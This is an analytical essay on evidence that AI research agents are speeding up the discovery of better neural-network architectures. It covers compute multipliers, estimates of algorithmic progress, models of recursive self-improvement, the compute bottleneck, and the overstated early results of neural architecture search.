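# Evidence that AI is rapidly discovering better model architectures

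## What a better architecture is worth, and what would count as a sign of rapid discovery

Automated architecture discovery is the use of AI systems to invent and test new designs for neural networks, the trained programs behind modern AI. Human researchers have done most of the inventing and testing so far, but research agents now do some of it. These agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment and use the result. If they found many much better designs quickly, AI progress could speed up, and the improved systems might find even better designs. To recognize this early, forecasters need some idea of what a better design is worth and how far any one observation should change a forecast.

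### Transformers and their rivals

An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and the way they pass and store information. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the numbers the layers use in their calculations. Most large language models use some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a stack of layers. Each layer has one part that processes every token separately and another, called attention, that lets a token use information from the tokens before it.

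Attention is a weighted lookup. The network computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At token $t$ it compares the query with the key of every token so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions (leaving out a scaling factor):

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}\, v_i$$

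Because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, its computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a text a hundred times longer needs ten thousand times as much computation. The memory for stored keys and values grows in proportion to length. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) counts both the computation and the memory among the main bottlenecks of the standard design.

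Linear attention replaces the growing list with a fixed-size table. In its simplest form, the network adds each new token to the table, $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, and uses the query to compute the output, $o_t = S_t q_t$. The work per token stays constant, so the total grows only in proportion to length. State-space layers also carry a running state, but *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies them separately because their update rules come from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A fixed-size state cannot hold everything, and purely linear models may lose some of full attention's ability to retrieve a particular detail from far back, according to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026).

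Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers and use a mechanism that needs less compute in the rest. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as released models in which a minority of layers use full attention and the others use linear attention or windowed attention, which looks back only a set distance. Hybrids also give a sense of how large the design space is. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats the placement of full attention as a choice of $K$ layers out of $L$. For four layers out of 32, there are 35,960 possible placements, not counting changes to the layers themselves.

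### What belongs to the architecture

Researchers measure a new design against an existing one, called the baseline. A fair test uses matched compute, so both designs get the same total training computation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Every Attention Matters* (2025) made this comparison between hybrids and a pure full-attention model. It trained both at a range of FLOP budgets, fitted a curve of training loss (prediction error) to each, and found that the hybrids had lower loss across the range. Even a hybrid with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer did well at the larger budgets.

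Such tests mostly use proxy models, which are small enough to train cheaply. In its main comparison, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tests six hybrids against a full-attention baseline at 15 to 104 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables that represent the vocabulary. At 477 million, it tests only the baseline and one hybrid. Finding out whether a gain transfers, that is, persists on larger models or other tasks, takes separate experiments.

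Four other things can be mistaken for an architectural gain, and data is the largest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, a very small budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while six years of better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The recipes include both the architecture and the optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the parameters), so architecture alone contributed even less. But Patel and Han caution that many changes to models matter because they keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

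Tuning is harder to spot. If a team carefully tunes the learning rate for its own design but uses default settings for the baseline, it will measure a gain even if the design is no better. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that researchers long thought the optimiser SGD was inherently worse than another optimiser, Adam, for training transformers, until later work with the right settings nearly closed the gap. Gains can also come from better use of hardware. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with less traffic to and from memory, which saves hours without changing the FLOP count or the design.

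The drop in the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, combines several kinds of progress. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat, a recent open project, matches it on one set of benchmarks for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes guesses that the roughly 600-fold saving splits into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from data, 2.5-fold from engineering for the particular machines, and 5-fold from the learning algorithm, which includes architecture. Byrnes is an outsider and presents these figures as rough. Still, a 600-fold saving could include only a modest architectural advance.

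### The compute multiplier, and how to turn it into months

The compute multiplier measures how much a new design improves on an old one. If the old design needs compute $C$ to reach some level of performance, and the new one needs only $C/m$, the multiplier is $m$. To find it, researchers train both designs at several compute budgets, plot performance against compute for each, and take the ratio of budgets at equal performance. Gundlach and colleagues write $m$ as a function of $C$ because some designs have a larger advantage in larger training runs.

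In a passage quoted by Byrnes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. These gains do not simply multiply when changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues measured a total gain of 7.9 from combining changes whose separate gains multiplied out to 21.7. Ten announced gains of 1.3-fold are therefore unlikely to produce the 14-fold gain that multiplication would give.

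A multiplier means more to a forecaster as time. If algorithms in general improve $g$-fold a year, a gain of $m$ is worth

$$12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \ \text{months}.$$

A 1.3-fold gain equals about 2.9 months of ordinary progress if $g = 3$, and about 1.8 months if $g = 6$. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, makes the same comparison for the transformer. It estimates the transformer's advantage over earlier designs at about 7-fold and the total gain over nine years at about 20,000-fold, so the most successful architecture in the field was worth nearly two years of progress.

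### How fast algorithms improve

All this depends on $g$, which nobody knows well. The usual starting point is the 2024 paper, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a little under a 3-fold reduction a year.

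A newer estimate doubles the rate, to about 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. The 6-fold figure uses the average of the three families. Using one family alone gives 4-fold and another gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold.

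The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by a member of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates how fast the smallest training budget that reached each of a series of capability levels had fallen since 2023. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The post distinguishes this "catch-up" rate from progress at the frontier. The distinction matters here because a follower can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), which reduces the training budget needed for an existing capability without making a new one reachable. The rates for single capability levels range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion under the post, a critic took this wide spread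 as a sign that the method is unreliable, and added that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. The author agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, and gave 20-fold as an overall expectation for catch-up, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

There are also reasons to think the rate is lower. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less data, a regression attributes too little of the improvement to scale and too much to the passing of time. The exponent that links data to loss is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 paper. On what Whitfill calls a first pass, the estimated growth rate would then be about nine times too high,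 and correcting it would reduce a 3-fold yearly gain to something like 1.13-fold. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the regression by running experiments and estimated a gain of 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023, though they had to extrapolate from models of under 30 million parameters.

Anson Ho, who works at the research group Epoch AI, has since assessed most of these numbers, including his own. In the group's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says his answer might change from day to day.

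| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Worth of a 1.3-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public model recipes, no data, small scale | 1.24× | 14.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | architecture and training recipe, no data | 2.1× | 4.2 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining, data included | about 3× | 2.9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | mostly pretraining, frontier models | 6× | 1.8 months |
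| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10× | 1.4 months |
| MIRI, median | catch-up, post-training included | 16× | 1.1 months |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The top row, a 1.3-fold gain, is the most interesting for architecture. Such a gain equals weeks or a few months of progress from everything that makes training more efficient, but more than a year of progress at the slower rate recorded for public model recipes. An agent that found several such gains in a year, and found that they still worked when combined at scale, would therefore be well ahead of the human pace in its own field, even if the overall pace of AI progress hardly changed.

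### When an observation is a sign

The claim is that automated research is markedly speeding up the discovery of better architectures. An observation supports this claim only to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

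Suppose a forecaster gives the claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a result that she would have expected with 60% probability if discovery were speeding up and 20% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds become 3 to 4 and her probability rises to 43%. If the result had failed to appear, the ratio would have been 40% to 80%, and her probability would have fallen to 11%. A company's announcement that its agents have found a 1.2-fold multiplier would move her less, because companies find those all the time. She might have expected such news with 90% probability if discovery were speeding up and 75% if it were not, which gives a ratio of 1.2 and raises her probability from 20% to 23%. All these probabilities are illustrative. Ratios from several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent, and two announcements about one model on one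 benchmark are not.

Indicators differ in timing as well as strength. A leading indicator appears before progress speeds up, and a lagging one only afterward. If an agent's design beat a strong baseline at proxy scale, that would be leading evidence, because months may pass before anyone trains a large model on it, if anyone does. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues provides a lagging indicator. When they doubled the speed of progress in simulations, their method detected the change within two to three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories without any acceleration. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.6, enough to raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to 40%. An alarm also wouldn't show that architecture was the cause. On real data, the method finds that the pace of progress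 nearly doubled from April 2024, but Ho and colleagues credit much of the faster progress after September 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were mainly a change in training and use.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and concluded that new data might not settle the dispute between people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. An observation that both groups predict has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The workshop's participants still wanted better indicators.

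Two kinds of evidence could be signs of rapid discovery. The first is architectures from automated research that beat good baselines at matched compute and keep their advantage in larger models. The second is language-model reasoning that is cheap and either original or reliable, because reasoning is used both to come up with ideas and to carry out the tests. A reliable agent without much imagination could still work through the 35,960 placements of four attention layers, or a sensible sample of them, provided that it writes correct code and does not mistake a lucky run for a real improvement. An original but unreliable agent might think of a layer that nobody has tried, but then need a person or a second program to find out whether it works. Low cost matters in both cases because most ideas fail, and a lab can afford many failures only if each is cheap. However, cheaper reasoning does not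 lower the price of the compute used in the training runs that test the ideas.

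## Theory: when better designs would speed up later discoveries

Suppose a lab finds an architecture with a compute multiplier of 2 and nothing else changes. Later models keep the advantage, but progress continues at its old pace from a higher level. The pace rises only if the better model also makes the next discovery easier, by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of discoveries. Several researchers have expressed this condition as a formula, and they largely agree on its form but much less on the numbers that go into it.

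### Forethought's model

The simplest formula comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought imagines AI systems that do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one system, which writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and the intervals shrink so quickly that an unlimited number would fit into eight months, though real software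 would reach a physical limit first.

To put this in general terms, let $A$ be the efficiency of the software and $Q$ the total research input so far. The model has two equations:

$$A = Q^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = kA$$

The first describes how hard discoveries are to make. Each time total research doubles, efficiency doubles $r$ times. The second is the feedback: more efficient software means more copies on the same chips, so research input arrives in proportion to $A$. To double $A$, total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many copies are working on it, so it takes

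$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

times as long. With $r = 2$, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. With $r = 1$ the doublings are equally long, and with $r = 0.7$ each takes about 1.35 times as long as the last.

The same reasoning applies to gains of any size. After a design that multiplies efficiency by $m$, the next gain of that size takes $m^{1/r-1}$ times as long. For a 1.3-fold gain, that is about 12% less time if $r = 2$ and about 12% more if $r = 0.7$. People outside the lab would not notice this difference among the ordinary delays of research. After a 7-fold gain, the estimated gain from the transformer, the next one would take 0.38 times as long if $r = 2$ and 2.3 times as long if $r = 0.7$.

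Even when $r$ is below 1, progress can be very fast for a while, so a year of rapid progress would not show that the process sustains itself. Forethought supposes that full automation cuts the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one month. If $r$ is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year.

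The model makes the strong assumptions that AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and every gain in efficiency turns into more researchers of the same quality. If people still supply part of the work, research input grows more slowly than $A$ and the second equation fails. Forethought bases the power law in the first equation partly on industries such as solar panels, where costs fall by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. It admits that most of the support for the power law is speculative or indirect.

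*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* replaces full automation with gradual automation, which adds a second requirement. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold everything else back. The paper tests both requirements in 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published ranges. Both hold in 49% of the simulations, but this figure depends on the chosen ranges, and the paper does not present it as a probability. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80%. Efficiency here means the cost of running models, which determines how many automated researchers a lab can afford. Linear attention can directly enlarge this workforce by making long texts cheaper to process, but an architecture that only makes training cheaper cannot.

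### What is known about r

If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with both measured in logarithms. Researchers can therefore estimate $r$ from human work, before any automation. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives its own estimate, based mainly on the cost of running language models, and lists others. Of the estimates selected here, those for language models and computer vision are by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

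| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Length of next doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models, mainly running cost | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |

The last column follows from the formula. Three of the four ranges include 1, so we cannot tell from the data with any confidence whether progress would speed up or slow down.

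Forethought reads the evidence a little more favourably. It starts from similar estimates, but raises them to a best guess of 1 to 4 because they mostly leave out improvements after pretraining and new capabilities, each of which might double $r$. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added compute.

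Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if $r$ stayed at the higher values, between 1.2 and 1.9, after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. They call the evidence preliminary and the modelling assumptions stylized. That seems right, since the calculation takes a ratio estimated from human research and applies it to very different conditions.

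### Burtsev's threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a question that applies before full automation. If AI gets slightly better at research, does that small gain grow or fade as it passes from one generation of models to the next? The answer depends on a ratio that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

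Here $a$ is the strength of the feedback, or how much a small rise in AI research ability would increase the productivity of later research if labs could use all of it. The factor $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of this gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches a successor model. The denominator $\sigma$ is the rate at which further improvement becomes harder. Gains amplify from cycle to cycle if the ratio is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Forethought's model is the special case in which the whole gain gets through ($\chi = 1$) and a 1% more efficient AI supplies 1% more research ($a = 1$). Difficulty then rises at the rate $\sigma = 1/r$, so the ratio is $r$.

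Forethought has no counterpart to $\chi$, which may be the most important of the three for architectures. A research agent could produce a thousand good designs a month, but if no lab trains a large model with any of them, $\chi$ is close to zero and the designs don't help the next round of research.

The ratio does not depend on the overall speed of research. More money, compute or staff speeds up both the feedback and the rise in difficulty, so Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. The ratio also does not depend on the delay $\tau$ between an improvement and the better research it leads to, but this delay limits how fast amplification can go. A small gain cannot grow faster than $\ln \mathcal{R}_{AI} / \tau$, however productive the research is. With a ratio of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the gain would take at least 1.9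 years to double, so a lab could be over the threshold for a long time before its progress looked unusual.

A new architecture can also change the ratio itself. In the version of the model with a limited stock of discoveries, difficulty is $\sigma = \beta/(X - x)$, where $x$ is current capability, $X$ is the limit of the present research paradigm and $\beta$ is a constant. As $x$ approaches $X$, difficulty rises without bound and amplification stops. A major architectural advance can raise $X$. If capability is 0.5 and the limit rises from 1 to 1.5, the remaining distance doubles, difficulty halves and the ratio doubles, which could take a field from well below the threshold to well above it. AI progress could therefore go through several bursts, each starting with a new paradigm and ending when that paradigm is exhausted. A design that only makes the existing paradigm more efficient raises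 $x$ but not $X$, which leaves less room for the next design to improve on it.

Burtsev chose the values in his scenarios to illustrate different regimes, and says that no one has directly estimated $a$ or the constant behind rising difficulty. He also shows that several labs, each below the threshold, can be above it as a group if improvements spread easily among them. That may matter for architecture, where much of the work is public.

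### Whether the loop is strong enough today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) tries to estimate the strength of the feedback loop, which it defines as the product of three responses: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without growth in staff or compute.

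The first factor is again the ratio of two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to have been growing about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, meaning that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. The middle factor is almost unknown, so they calculate the value that would make the product of all three equal 1. That value is $1/6.5$, or about 15% more research productivity for each point of capability.

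The paper then compares this with Anthropic's recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower. It concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

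This verdict is sensitive to the first factor. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still triple, the factor is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. With Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 2.1-fold yearly gain, the threshold rises to about 23%. Research inputs may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold a year. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress did not speed up to match, faster growth in inputs would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, co-wrote the paper, and in a note on it they call the calibration a loose first draft. They consider the effect of model capability on the rate of algorithmic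 progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Averages over all of AI research can also hide an imbalance between its parts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, where total compute is the sum of what each uses and AI improves only one. If each process uses half of the compute at the start, even an infinite improvement in one can only double overall efficiency, and progress then stalls until AI can help with the other. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with architectures, which take many resources to check. An agent that speeds up existing code is therefore weak evidence of lasting acceleration. Good architectures from agents would be stronger evidence, because they would show AI making progress on a part of research where Cunningham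 and colleagues expect it to get stuck.

### The compute objection

The most serious objection to all these models is that testing ideas takes compute. If compute is fixed, a million automated researchers can produce far more ideas than a thousand people, but they can't test many more of them, so discoveries would hardly become more frequent.

Whether this is right depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the condition for explosive growth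 is $r > 1$, as in Forethought's model. If it is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping. Explosive growth would then require discoveries to get so much easier as software improves that a constant human workforce could produce an explosion by itself, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Their first estimate is 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. Their second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, instead of raw compute. That estimate is about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same history supports both estimates. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies shifted their spending toward it, as you'd expect if it could replace people. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than salaries. If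 researchers could not do without experiments, companies would still shift their spending toward them, and they did.

The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over the years, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

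Forethought offers several replies to the objection. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same hardware can run more experiments over time. Small experiments can also replace large ones: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. With abundant labour, a lab could choose its experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, stop a run once the result is clear, and learn more from each one.

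The first reply works only if old experiment sizes remain informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also improve the largest training runs, so the number of experiments at the frontier stays the same. Small tests have a similar limit. If researchers can always extrapolate from a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests, but this one-time gain leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible with more research, but say that settling the question requires more data. The third reply, better choice of experiments, seems the strongest because it depends directly on the quality of the automated researchers, though nobody has measured how much it would help.

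The objection applies more strongly to architecture than to some other parts of AI research. Forethought also suggests that labs could turn to prompting and the software around a model, where experiments need little compute, but that would mean fewer new architectures. Some designs also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until training compute has grown enough to use them. But they add that researchers may have found mostly large-scale designs because compute was growing, and would look for different ones if that growth stopped.

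Training time is a separate limit, because a new architecture usually needs a new training run. Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more. A lab can shorten its runs by giving up some capability. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make runs three times shorter and still leave a 10-fold gain for a larger model. If runs keep getting shorter, training time would delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

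### What an observer should measure

According to Forethought, an observer needs to track the growth of both software efficiency and research effort. If a lab's algorithms improve twice as fast because it has put a hundred times as many agents to work, that suggests a low $r$. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives priority to measuring how fast the efficiency of running frontier models improves. In its simulations, knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%.

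Burtsev wants to track the feedback over several development cycles. An observer would estimate how much an improvement in AI research ability raises later productivity, how much of the gain reaches successor models, how long a cycle takes, and how quickly progress gets harder for the same resources. They would also estimate how much each lab gains from improvements made elsewhere. The warning sign would be that each gain in research ability becomes more effective at producing the next. Burtsev thinks this might be detectable before the most visible phase of acceleration.

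The companies hold most of the data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for: the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running models. They also propose an easy test of the compute objection, in which companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is probably the better guide.

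For each new architecture, these measurements would cover the compute and working time spent finding it, the smallest test that correctly predicted its advantage at full size, and the delay before a released model used it. With automated researchers and a fixed compute budget, the time between confirmed gains of equal size would shrink from one model generation to the next if $r$ were above 1, and grow if it were below 1. If a lab kept adding chips during the same period, that time could shrink even with a low $r$.

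## What earlier automated searches showed about false alarms

Programs that design neural networks are older than research agents. From 2016 on, researchers reported that several automated searches had produced designs that beat the best human ones. When others repeated the comparisons under stricter conditions, much of the advantage disappeared. The mistakes that inflated the early results are easy to repeat when judging agents' work.

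### The first large search

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) represents a network's structure as a string of symbols. A small network, the controller, generates the string one choice at a time, starting with the height, width and number of filters in the first layer, then the same for the next layer. The system builds and trains the network that the string describes, called a child network. The child's accuracy on data it was not trained on determines the controller's reward.

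The controller then adjusts its own parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid a_{k,1},\dots,a_{k,t-1})\,(R_k-b)$$

where $a_{k,t}$ is choice number $t$ in design number $k$, $m$ is the number of designs in the batch, $R_k$ is a design's reward and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. If a child does better than the average, the choices that produced it become more probable.

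Every design needs its own training run, so the method required a lot of computing. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 image networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), this took three to four weeks, or between 17,000 and 22,000 GPU-days.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, Zoph and Le reported an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for DenseNet, a comparable human design. That is a difference of nine pictures in a test set of 10,000. The design their search produced had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le lowered it to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer, which raised the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million. Another version of DenseNet reached 3.46% with 25.6 million parameters.

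The result on language was better. The controller designed a recurrent cell, a unit that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the new cell had a perplexity of 64.0, while the best earlier model of about the same size had 66.0. (A perplexity of 64 means that predicting the next word is roughly as hard as guessing among 64 equally likely words, so lower is better.) A larger version reached 62.4. The cell also worked in Google's translation system, a task the search had not used, where it scored half a point higher on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, than the LSTM, the usual recurrent cell of the time. Zoph and Le also ran a random search for comparison, and the controller found better cells for the same number of trained models.

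The search did find an improvement, but people soon did better. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists a perplexity of 57.3 for an ordinary LSTM with better regularisation (protection against memorising the training text). The search also could not have produced a transformer, because all of the about $6 \times 10^{16}$ cells in its space were recurrent. Research agents write their own code and so don't have this particular limit, which is a reason not to expect exactly the same history again.

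### Random search and training tricks

Later methods let all candidate designs share one set of parameters, which reduced the computation for a search to about that of training a single network. Two of the best known were ENAS and DARTS. Both papers compared their method with random search, but the ENAS paper tested a single random design and the DARTS paper tested eight on text.

To test random search fairly, Li and Talwalkar ran two versions of it. The first trains many random designs briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. It evaluated more than 300 designs for the Penn Treebank in two GPU-days. The second also picks designs at random but evaluates them using parameters shared across designs.

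| Method | Perplexity on text | Error on images |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared parameters | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Ordinary LSTM with tuned settings | 56.3 | – |
| LSTM with a better output layer, human design | 54.4 | – |

The image errors are averages over ten runs, except for ENAS, where 2.89% is a best result. The best run of random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%. DARTS did slightly better than random search on images, but on text a random search did slightly better than DARTS, and a human design did better than all the searched designs.

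Even these small differences are doubtful. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with shared parameters using new seeds (the random numbers that set a network's starting parameters and the order of its data), the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5, a larger difference than the gap between DARTS and ENAS. Brief training could also give misleading rankings. Of four DARTS designs for images, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. Of 12 papers on new search methods at the major conferences since 2018, none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

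Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random choice on five image collections. For each combination of method and collection, they trained eight designs from the search and eight random designs from the same space, all with the same training procedure. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched designs were worse on average than the random ones. Only one method beat random choice on all five collections.

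The training procedure affected accuracy far more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained random designs on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of tricks, such as altering the training pictures, training for longer and widening the layers. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between the simplest and most elaborate procedures, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full set of tricks, the best of eight random designs was within 0.25 points of the best published result.

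The search spaces also left little to discover. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and all of them reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy. When they replaced the space's building blocks with deliberately worse ones, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy came from the overall layout, which people had fixed by hand. Similarly, when an agent starts from a strong human design and can change only a few parts of it, most of the final performance may come from the original design.

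### Changes to the transformer

Researchers then applied automated search to the transformer. The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search that started with the original design. Primer (2021) came from a search for more efficient language models. Many networks set negative numbers to zero between two steps of a layer, and one of Primer's changes was to also square the positive ones.

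Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested the Evolved Transformer along with dozens of changes proposed by people. They rebuilt each design in Google's T5 code, trained it at about the size or operation count of a 223-million-parameter baseline, and kept most training settings fixed. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement, and the Evolved Transformer was among the designs that generally did poorly.

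Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, because errors in reimplementing the techniques could explain such a result. All six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. But many of the successful changes came from the same codebase, which suggests that a gain can depend on coding details that nobody thinks of as part of the design.

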